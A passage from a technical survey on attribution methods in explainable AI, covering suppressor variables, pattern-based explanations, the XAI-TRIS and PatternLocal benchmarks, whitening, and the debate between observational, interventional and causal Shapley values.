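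Sadeghi and Becker measured both in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used a family of directions, $(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta$. As $\lambda$ increases, the direction turns from the filter towards the difference of means, just as the weight penalty turns a linear model's weights towards the signal. They compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

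Detection worked best when $\lambda$ was about equal to the average variance of the activations within a class. At that value, a random example with the concept scored higher than a random example without it 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the difference of means. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between 10 and 316 times that variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. In 59 of the 60 combinations of ten layers, three models and two concepts, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the difference of means as the best direction for detection.

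How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction that best detected the concept had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56 per cent better than the difference of means. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text to find the directions and to steer, that gain disappeared in two of the models and shrank in the third. For a third concept, whether the model can answer a question, the result varied by model. Steering towards "unknown" along the difference of means made LLaMA decline more of the questions it was unsure about than steering along the probe's direction did, but in Qwen and Gemma the two directions worked about equally well.

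## Which methods find the signal when the true answer is known?

Researchers who build a synthetic dataset choose which features contain the signal, so they know the right answer. BlockMNIST was one such dataset, but its noise was not useful to a model. Stefan Haufe, who led the neuroimaging paper on weights and patterns, has since worked with colleagues on datasets whose noise is correlated between features, so a good model has to cancel it.

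This work restates the distractor argument in terms of suppressor variables. Kindermans and colleagues divide each input into a signal and a distractor, which nobody can observe separately. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, ask instead whether a feature is statistically associated with the target, which anyone with labelled data can test. They propose that a feature $X_j$ may count as important for a target $Y$ only if the two are statistically dependent:

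$$X_j \text{ is important} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y.$$

A suppressor fails this condition even if the model relies on it heavily. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a model may ignore a feature that is associated with the target.

In one medical example, a physiological marker reveals a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, who get the disease equally often. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. Sex then influences the prediction, and a clinician who saw it highlighted might wrongly conclude that it was a risk factor.

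Unlike a suppressor, a confounder is associated with the target. For example, a watermark may appear mainly on images of one class, and a model that relies on it may fail when it is absent. But *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark can also act purely as a suppressor and still get a high score, and that attribution alone can't distinguish this case from a model that has learned a shortcut.

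### Two features with correlated noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated how the common methods score a suppressor. Their target $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are two features:

$$x_1 = y + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2.$$

The noise terms are Gaussian, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. Only the first feature is associated with $y$. The best classifier is linear, with weights

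$$w \propto \left(1,\; -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\right).$$

The ratio $c\,s_1/s_2$ is the slope of the best prediction of $\eta_1$ from $\eta_2$. The classifier therefore uses the second feature to predict the noise in the first and subtracts that prediction. With $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, the weights are $(1, -1.01)$, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's. Adding the suppressor raises the best possible accuracy from 87 to 97 per cent.

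The suppressor's entry in the pattern is its covariance with the output:

$$\mathrm{cov}[x_2,\, w^Tx] = c\,s_1 s_2 - \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,s_2^2 = 0.$$

This is exactly zero for any correlation and noise level. The first feature's entry is $1 + s_1^2(1 - c^2)$, which is 1.29 here.

Most other methods give the suppressor a non-zero score:

| Method | What it computes | Result for the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
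| Gradient, DeConvNet, Guided Backprop | Derivative of the output | Its weight |
| LIME | Weights of a linear model fitted to the outputs for altered copies of the input | Roughly proportional to its weight |
| Integrated gradients | Weight times distance from the baseline | Non-zero unless it equals its baseline |
| SHAP, features treated as independent | Average effect of adding the feature, over all orders | Its weight times its value |
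| SHAP, correlations included | The same, with missing features predicted from known ones | Non-zero, and depends on both features |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output at each value of the feature | A sloping line |
| Counterfactual | Smallest change to the input that reverses the decision | Changes about as much as the informative feature |
| Pixel flipping | Increase in squared error when the feature is removed | 0.25, against 1.02 for the informative feature |
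| Permutation importance | Increase in squared error when the feature's values are shuffled | 0.51, against 1.91 |
| FIRM | How much the expected output varies with the feature's value | 0 |
| Linear pattern, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Covariance with the output, multiplied by the weight in PatternAttribution | 0 |

The numbers for pixel flipping and permutation importance follow from the paper's formulas when the weight vector has length 1. The paper's formula for integrated gradients contains squared inputs, which can't be right when the gradient is constant, but the conclusion that the suppressor gets a score is correct.

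Looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because the suppressor can have the larger weight, as it does in this example.

FIRM and the pattern give the suppressor a score of zero because they measure how the output varies with one feature when everything else varies as it naturally does. Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to the use of the training data's correlation structure, but that isn't enough by itself, because the version of SHAP that includes the correlations still gives the suppressor a nonzero score.

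The patch-erasing experiments on VGG-16 were a form of pixel flipping. Removing a suppressor makes the model worse, so this test can give a map a higher score for including one. A high score is therefore not evidence that a map has found the signal.

### A linear task on small images

Wilming and colleagues tested the methods on images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal occupied the two left corners, a distractor occupied the two upper corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of several signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which were almost always right when the signal was strongest.

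The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen pixel without signal. Guessing gives 0.5. At the strongest signal, scores were close to 1 for the linear pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution. SHAP, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition did moderately well, while LIME and two permutation methods levelled off at about 0.6. LRP and the permutation methods even gave the lower left corner, which contained signal but no distractor, much lower scores than the upper right, which contained distractor but no signal. A second measure, which penalises false alarms and mostly ignores missed signal pixels, produced a similar ranking.

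The pattern methods were almost guaranteed to succeed. In these data, a pixel is associated with the class exactly when it covaries with the class. A pattern is the covariance of each pixel with the model's output, which closely follows the class when the model is accurate, so the pattern methods calculate nearly the same thing that defines the correct answer. The other methods' failures are more informative because they show that suppressors can receive scores large enough to hide the signal.

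For single images, the maps from PatternNet and PatternAttribution barely resembled the image being explained and closely matched the average map. This is unavoidable with a linear model, and it did no harm here because the signal was in the same place in every image.

### Tetrominoes

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, made the task harder. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four blocks, in the form of a T or an L. There are four tasks, with 40,000 images for each combination of task and background:

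| Task | What determines the class | PatternNet and PatternAttribution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background | Strong |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, multiplied with the background | Weaker |
| Translated and rotated | A T or an L anywhere, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees | Worse than on the fixed-position tasks |
| XOR | Both shapes in fixed places, each added or subtracted; the class depends on whether their signs match | Best of all methods |

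The background is white noise, smoothed noise or an ImageNet photograph. Smoothing creates suppressors because it makes nearby pixels similar. A model can then use a pixel just outside the tetromino to estimate the background brightness underneath the shape, and subtract it. The accuracies suggest that the models did this. On the linear task, a linear model was right 89.7 per cent of the time with white noise and 100 per cent with smoothed noise, even though the signal made up a smaller share of the smoothed image (0.02 instead of 0.03).

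Clark and colleagues compared 16 methods on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. One measure was the share of a map's total score that fell on the true pixels. Another was the earth mover's distance, the average distance the scores would have to move to turn the map into the correct one. It penalises a false positive near the true pixels less than one far from them.

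No method was best on every task. Most did worse with smoothed noise than with white noise, as the suppressor argument predicts. With smoothed noise, a Laplace filter, which detects edges without using the network, beat nearly all of them on the XOR task and the translated and rotated task. The comparison on the translated and rotated task is a little unfair, because the networks needed a strong signal to learn it, which made the shapes conspicuous enough for any edge detector to find.

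PatternNet and PatternAttribution are weak on most of the non-linear tasks, which is a serious problem for methods designed to remove distractors. Clark and colleagues observe that both methods seem to learn the complete signal (both shapes) from the training data as a whole. This suits the XOR task, where both shapes appear in every image, but not tasks where a shape moves, because a learned pattern fails when the signal is sometimes in one feature and sometimes in another. The XOR result comes only from the fully connected network, because the convolutional networks built for the pattern software had trouble learning that task. In an earlier version with 8-by-8-pixel images, neither method had a clear lead in most settings.

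The XOR task also shows a gap in the definition of importance. Each shape is added in half the images of each class and subtracted in the other half, so no pixel on its own is associated with the class. No pixel would therefore be important under the linear benchmark's definition, although Clark and colleagues state that their answer key agrees with that definition on this task. The key counts the tetromino pixels as important because the researchers built the classes from the tetrominoes. With real data, one would have to test whether combinations of features are associated with the target. But a suppressor is also informative in combination with other features, so that test would no longer exclude it.

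### One pattern for each image

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a remedy called PatternLocal. PatternNet fits a pattern to each unit and uses it for every image. PatternLocal instead fits a single pattern to the whole network in the neighbourhood of the image to be explained:

1. Approximate the network near that image with a linear model, for example by LIME or by taking the gradient. Call its weights $w$.
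2. Take the training images and give each a weight that decreases with its distance from the image. The function that sets these weights is called a kernel.
3. Compute the linear model's output, $\tilde y = w^Tx$, for each training image.
4. Regress each feature on that output, using the weights from step 2.

The map is then

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_K[x, \tilde y]}{\mathrm{var}_K[\tilde y] + \lambda},$$

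where $K$ marks averages weighted by the kernel and $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the estimate stable. With $\lambda = 0$ and equal weights for all images, this is Haufe and colleagues' formula applied to the local linear model. Gjølbye and colleagues use the output $\tilde y$ rather than the true label because the label would explain the task instead of the network. The method also needs no chain of layer-by-layer multiplications, which is what made PatternAttribution's maps nearly the same for every class.

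Their example is a small XOR problem with three independent hidden quantities, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$, each averaging zero. The features are

$$x = (s_1 + d,\;\; s_2 - d,\;\; d),$$

and the class is the sign of $s_1s_2$. The third feature is a suppressor, which the model needs to remove $d$ from the other two. The function $f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$ equals $s_1s_2$ and so classifies perfectly. Its gradient is

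$$w = (x_2 + x_3,\;\; x_1 - x_3,\;\; x_1 - x_2 - 2x_3) = (s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2).$$

Suppose that $s_1 = 2$, $s_2 = -1$ and $d = 0.5$, which gives the input $(2.5, -1.5, 0.5)$. The gradient is $(-1, 2, 3)$, so the suppressor has the largest weight. For any other example, the local linear model outputs

$$-(s_1 + d) + 2(s_2 - d) + 3d = -s_1 + 2s_2.$$

The distractor has cancelled, so this output has no covariance with the third feature. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ both have variance 1, PatternLocal's map is $(-0.2, 0.4, 0)$.

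However, this zero is exact only if the kernel gives all examples the same weight. The paper's proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but the covariances among examples close to a given input are different. If $d$ also has variance 1 and the kernel is Gaussian with a width of 1, the map becomes $(-0.08, 0.23, 0.15)$, and the suppressor's score is larger in magnitude than the first feature's. As the kernel narrows further, the map approaches a multiple of the gradient. In the paper's simulation with 2,500 examples, the suppressor's average score was almost zero, so the kernel was presumably wide. A wide kernel removes suppressors better but makes the map less specific to the image.

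### How well does PatternLocal work?

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on three of the XAI-TRIS tasks, omitting the multiplicative one. With a fully connected network, it clearly beat LIME, integrated gradients and the other attribution methods on the XOR task and the translated and rotated task. When the translated and rotated shapes appeared over smoothed noise, it still beat those methods but did no better than the edge detectors, and sometimes did worse. They did not compare it with PatternNet or PatternAttribution.

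The best evidence that PatternLocal deals with suppressors comes from an experiment that kept the signal strength fixed and gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise. The other methods' maps got worse as the share of smoothed noise increased, while PatternLocal's stayed about as good.

The second dataset consists of brain scans with artificial lesions, which have either compact or irregular outlines. A convolutional network learned to tell the two kinds apart. PatternLocal and LIME scored groups of neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, because there were far more pixels than training images. Lower values are better in all columns:

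| Method | Earth mover's distance, full map | Share of score outside lesions, full map | Earth mover's distance, scores above 0.9 only | Share outside lesions, scores above 0.9 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

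On full maps, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and worse than the gradient methods and even the edge detector. It had the lowest distance only when the researchers discarded all scores below 0.9, and even then a larger share of its score fell outside the lesions than with integrated gradients. Superpixels put it at a disadvantage, since a superpixel that contains part of a lesion usually contains healthy tissue too. The gradient methods' high scores were in the right place only about half the time. Still, these figures don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

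The tuning is a bigger concern because it used the true answer, which someone explaining a real model doesn't have. For each dataset and signal strength, the researchers tried 200 settings and kept the one whose maps came closest to the true answer on validation images. PatternLocal had four parameters to tune, LIME had one, and the plain gradient had none. One of PatternLocal's four was the width of the kernel, and the three-feature example shows how much that can matter.

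PatternLocal also needs representative training data near every image it explains, which may be unavailable for privacy reasons. Each feature must also mean roughly the same thing across images. Gjølbye and colleagues expect this to hold for medical scans taken from a standard view but not for ordinary photographs, which the dispute was originally about.

### Removing the correlations before training

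Without correlations between features, there would be no suppressors, so Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tried to remove the correlations from the data instead of correcting the map. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes all features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Some versions keep each new feature as close as possible to an original pixel, so the scores can still be displayed as an image. Clark and colleagues applied five such transformations, one of which only approximates whitening, to the 8 by 8 XAI-TRIS images with smoothed noise. They then trained new models on the transformed images and tested 16 attribution methods.

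On average across methods and tasks, three of the transformations made the maps almost as good as those with white noise. All three treat the pixels symmetrically. The other two helped less, and the benefit varied widely between attribution methods.

The two-feature example with $c = 0.8$ shows why whitening can help without solving the problem. After whitening, the covariance matrix is the identity, so the weights and the pattern point in the same direction. Symmetric whitening shrinks the second weight from 1.01 to 0.39 times the first. The weight doesn't reach zero because the new second feature contains a little of the original first feature. The new second feature is therefore associated with the target, but a viewer would see its score at the suppressor's position.

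Cholesky whitening, one of the two less successful transformations, processes the features in order. It only rescales the first feature, and it removes from each later one whatever the earlier ones predict. The suppressor's weight becomes exactly zero if it comes first, but is 0.63 times the other feature's weight if it comes second. In an image the order runs row by row from the top left, so the quality of the map can depend on where the object is.

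### Other answer keys

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, used small XAI-TRIS images to test a map that averages squared gradients over the whole training set. Like PatternNet's map, it did well when the shape stayed in one place and badly when the shape moved. On the multiplicative task, its overlap with the true pixels was 0.337, against 0.048 for integrated gradients. On the translated and rotated task, its overlap was 0.080, against 0.540 for integrated gradients. The models trained on correlated backgrounds did no better than chance, so the experiment did not test suppressors.

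Other benchmarks define the right answer by what the model does, so the same map can pass one test and fail another. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses hand-built networks and calculates the true attributions relative to a baseline. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines importance by intervening on the input. Changing a suppressor while holding the other features fixed changes the output, so a map that gives the suppressor zero importance is wrong under this definition.

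## Should an explanation credit features used only to cancel noise?

A benchmark can't settle whether a suppressor should get a score, because its designers have to decide that before they define the correct explanations. The benchmarks from Haufe, Wilming and colleagues' group follow the rule that an important feature must be statistically associated with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) makes this rule a general requirement, called the statistical association property. The opposing view is that an attribution describes a model, and a model that subtracts a suppressor does depend on it.

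### The argument from purposes

Haufe and colleagues argue that each common use of attribution maps assumes that highlighted features are associated with the target. A radiologist who sees irrelevant tissue highlighted may dismiss a cancer model as wrong. A biologist may plan an experiment around a highlighted gene. A loan applicant who is told to change something will expect the change to affect their real chance of repaying, as well as the bank's estimate of it. If the highlighted feature is a suppressor, the radiologist rejects a good model and the other two waste their effort. Suppressors are common, and in photographs they can include lighting and weather.

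The same paper argues that interpreting a model's weights requires knowing how its training data was generated. If $x_1 = y - x_2$, a model with weights $(1, 1)$ recovers $y$ by cancelling $x_2$. If the two features were instead independent, the same weights would add two separate pieces of evidence. A method that examines only the model's function can't tell these situations apart.

### Features in the world and inputs to a program

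Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had earlier defended the model-based view in a dispute about Shapley values. Because these values average a feature's effect over all orders of adding the features, they require a rule for what the model outputs when only a set $T$ of them is known. There are two main candidates:

$$v_{\text{obs}}(T) = \mathrm{E}[f(X) \mid X_T = x_T], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(T) = \mathrm{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})].$$

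The observational version fills in the missing features $X_{\bar T}$ with values that usually accompany those of the known features. The interventional version draws them from the data regardless of the known features.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature of the world, such as a patient's age, from the number entered into the program. Ages and diseases may be causally related in complicated ways, but the numbers entered always cause the output. To find out how much one number matters, we should change it and leave the others as they are, which breaks the correlations between them. This leads to the interventional version, which requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world.

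In their main example, the model outputs $x_1$ and does not use $x_2$, which is an exact copy of $x_1$. The observational version credits $x_2$, as it credited the unused features in Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes model. The interventional version gives $x_2$ zero credit.

They also compared the two versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, and found the interventional version much more accurate. But they defined the correct attribution as a feature's weight times its distance from its mean, which is exactly the interventional value in a linear model. The experiments therefore show how far the observational values depart from that definition, not whether the definition is right.

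### Two small cases

Two linear models illustrate the disagreement. In the noise-cancelling case, the PatternNet paper's two-feature example, the model needs $x_2$ to remove a distractor from $x_1$. In the ignored-copy case, $x_1$ equals the target $y$, and $x_2$ is a noisy copy of $y$ that the model ignores. Suppose $y$ and the noise terms $\varepsilon$ and $\nu$ are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1.

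| | Noise-cancelling case | Ignored-copy case |
|---|---|---|
| Features | $(y + \varepsilon,\; \varepsilon)$ | $(y,\; y + \nu)$ |
| Weights, which are also the gradient | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Pattern | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Weights times pattern | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Example input | (2.5, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Output | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interventional Shapley values | (2.5, −2) | (0.5, 0) |
| Observational Shapley values | (0.875, −0.375) | (0.125, 0.375) |
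| PatternAttribution | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

The gradient credits $x_2$ when the model uses it to cancel noise, but not when it is a copy that the model ignores. The pattern does the opposite. PatternAttribution uses the product of the two, so it credits $x_2$ in neither case. Observational Shapley values credit $x_2$ in both cases, and they give the ignored copy three times the score of the only feature the model uses.

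The association requirement forbids crediting $x_2$ in the noise-cancelling case but permits crediting the ignored copy, which is associated with the target. Model-based methods instead require that a feature the model doesn't use get zero. This forbids crediting the ignored copy but permits crediting $x_2$ in the noise-cancelling case. PatternAttribution obeys both rules. As a result, it returns the same map for both models, so the map can't show that only one of them needs $x_2$.

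### When the second sensor fails

Suppose $x_2$ comes from its own sensor, which gets stuck at zero. In the ignored-copy case, the output does not change. In the noise-cancelling case, the output for the example input rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the mean squared error over all inputs rises from 0 to 1. If the sensor instead sends a reading from another occasion, the error rises to 2, because the model subtracts unrelated noise and leaves the original noise in place. An engineer who relied on the map $(0.5, 0)$ would have no reason to monitor that sensor.

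Haufe and colleagues write that in their example with weights $(1, 1)$, interventions on the suppressor would not affect the model's output. This is true of changes in the world. In the noise-cancelling case, if the disturbance $\varepsilon$ grows by 1, both features grow by 1 and the output stays the same. But a sensor fault that changes $x_2$ alone does change the output. The two sides are partly talking about different interventions, one on the feature in the world and the other on the number the program receives.

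### Do patterns explain the data instead of the model?

A critic could object that the pattern describes correlations in the data and has little to do with the model. Gjølbye and colleagues reply that PatternLocal regresses the features on the output of its local linear surrogate for the network, not on the true label.

This reply only partly succeeds. In the ignored-copy case, the model is already linear, so the surrogate is the model itself, and its output is $x_1$. Regressing both features on that output over the whole dataset gives $(1, 1)$, so the feature the model ignores gets as much credit as the one it uses.

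A variation on the noise-cancelling case shows what the pattern does measure. Keep the data the same, but replace the model with a worse one that outputs $x_1$ alone. Its output is $y + \varepsilon$, and the pattern becomes

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x,\, y + \varepsilon]}{\mathrm{var}(y + \varepsilon)} = (1,\; 0.5).$$

So the pattern gives $x_2$ credit only under the model that ignores it. That model's output still contains the noise that $x_2$ records, while the better model uses $x_2$ to remove it. A pattern therefore depends on the model, but it shows what the model's output contains, not which inputs the model uses.

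The example also shows that a pattern computed from the output can violate the association requirement, since $x_2$ is unrelated to the target but still gets 0.5. Regressing on the label would give $(1, 0)$ and satisfy the requirement, but every model trained on these data would then get the same map. PatternLocal can't both satisfy the requirement and give maps that depend on the model unless the model removes the noise completely.

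### The same data with two right answers

Association is an imperfect guide even for someone who cares only about the world. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, give the example of an exam in which a student's points are

$$Y = 4X_1 + 2X_2,$$

where $X_1$ is 1 if the student did the homework and $X_2$ is 1 if the student attended a review session. Half of the students do the homework and half attend the session, but the two groups overlap little, because students who did the homework tend to skip the session. Attending adds two points. Yet students who attended average 3 points, and so do those who didn't, because fewer of the students who attended had done the homework. The session's covariance with the points is zero, so the pattern gives it no credit.

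Strictly, the association requirement would still allow $X_2$ a score, because students who attended get 2 or 6 points and the others get 0 or 4, so attendance and points are not independent. But if the features are jointly Gaussian with variance 1 and the same correlation of −0.5, $X_2$ and $Y$ are independent. The requirement then forbids crediting $X_2$, even though each unit of it adds two points to $Y$.

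These Gaussian data could equally come from a world in which $X_2$ is a pure suppressor. Let $Y$ and $X_2$ be independent with variances 12 and 1, and let $X_1 = Y/4 - X_2/2$. Rearranging gives $Y = 4X_1 + 2X_2$ again, and the variances, correlations and best model all match those of the Gaussian exam. But raising $X_2$ by 1 now lowers $X_1$ and has no effect on $Y$. The correct answer to whether $X_2$ affects $Y$ therefore differs between the two cases, and no method that examines only the data and the model can give both answers.

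Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, also conclude that causal knowledge is necessary. They measure how much a feature reveals about the target when someone sets the other features $S$ by hand, which they write as $\mathrm{do}(S)$:

$$I_{\mathrm{do}(S)}(X_j) = \mathrm{E}[Y \mid X_j, \mathrm{do}(S)] - \mathrm{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)].$$

A cc-Shapley value averages this over the possible sets $S$. In the suppressor example, setting $X_1$ by hand cuts its links to both $Y$ and $X_2$, so $X_2$ carries no information about $Y$ and gets zero. In the exam example, if doing the homework leads students to skip the session, setting $X_1$ by hand makes the session's effect visible, and $X_2$ gets a nonzero score.

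The method also has an answer to who should get the credit for cancelling noise. In the paper's main example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and the glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate intake, $Y$ is 1 for the 15 per cent of patients with diabetes, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. With a reading of 115, the probability of diabetes is about 90 per cent if the patient ate no carbohydrates, and below 0.1 per cent if the intake was 60. A good model therefore needs to know about breakfast. Observational Shapley values give a high intake a negative score, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes. The cc-Shapley value of carbohydrates is zero, and the benefit of correcting for them counts towards glucose, the feature that the correction cleans.

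This is a reasonable way to assign credit, but it requires a causal graph, which is rarely available. It also assumes that each feature means the same thing throughout the dataset, which isn't true of pixels in photographs. Because the formula uses the target instead of a model's output, the values describe the world and can't be used to determine what a particular model does.

### Scientific discovery

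For discovery, the ignored copy deserves credit and the suppressor doesn't, because the model is only a tool for learning about the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared observational and interventional Shapley values for this purpose, using the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 genes plus noise, then trained a sparse linear model to predict it. Ranking genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because a sparse model often picks one gene from a correlated group and ignores the rest. Training a less sparse model and using interventional values worked about as well and took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours.

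Observational Shapley values also credit suppressors, which the experiment didn't test. These values can even reverse the sign of a real risk factor. In a simulation by Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index was associated with a higher risk of diabetes. Its observational Shapley values were negative because the model also received the patient's blood sugar as an input, but its cc-Shapley values were positive.

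The pattern treats each feature separately, which avoids this error. But Martin and Haufe acknowledge that this approach misses interactions like the one in the XOR task.

### Recourse

Someone refused a loan may want to know what would change the decision. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from a lending site, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the average in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they ranked by interventional values. This was predictable, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the score changes when that feature is set to its average.

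The result concerns the bank's prediction, and Haufe and colleagues object that people usually want advice that also works in reality. A diabetes model that corrects for breakfast will predict a lower risk if the patient reports eating more, but a false report doesn't change the patient's health. Interventional values are the right choice for an applicant who only wants a different decision. Lowering the real risk of default requires knowing its causes, which neither weights nor patterns identify.

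### Debugging

A developer who wants to know which inputs could break a model, or which can safely be removed, needs the weights or interventional values. In the noise-cancelling case, $x_2$ has a pattern of zero, but removing it would make the model worse.

Looking for shortcuts is different, because a model may use a watermark as a shortcut to the class or only to cancel irrelevant variation. The second use can be harmless. *Feature salience* reports that image classifiers trained with watermarks or brightness changes unrelated to the class were just as accurate on images without them. Likewise, in the noise-cancelling case, the input without a disturbance is $(y, 0)$ and the output is still $y$. A developer can therefore use the weights to check whether the model reads the watermark, and separately check whether the watermark is associated with the class. If both are true, the watermark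 may be a shortcut.

### Checking for use of a protected attribute

Suppose a hiring test measures ability $y$ but gives one group an unfair advantage. The test score is $x_1 = y + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is 1 for the favoured group and −1 for the other, and $x_2 = \varepsilon$ records the group. Ability has the same distribution in both groups. A model with weights $(1, -1)$ subtracts the protected attribute $x_2$ from the test score, which removes the bias. If the company deletes the attribute and ranks candidates by $x_1$ alone, the weight on $x_2$ becomes zero, but the favoured group scores 2 points higher on average.

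The pattern detects that gap because, when an attribute has two groups, its covariance with the output is proportional to the difference between the groups' average outputs. In this example, the covariance is zero for the model that uses the attribute and positive for the one that doesn't. Haufe and colleagues similarly note that in hiring, a non-zero weight on a protected attribute may mean that the model exploits the attribute or that it removes the attribute's influence. An auditor should check the weights or interventional values if a rule forbids using the attribute at all, and check the pattern or simply compare the averages if the rule forbids unequal average scores.

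Chen and colleagues suggest using observational Shapley values to find hidden reliance on an excluded attribute. They trained a model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict deaths within five years, without giving it body mass index. The observational values still assigned body mass index importance because it correlates with the other features. But in the hiring example, observational values credit the group under both models, although only one model favours a group, so they can raise a suspicion of bias but cannot confirm it. Practice is not settled either. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses both kinds of Shapley value to audit four prediction tasks based on US census data.
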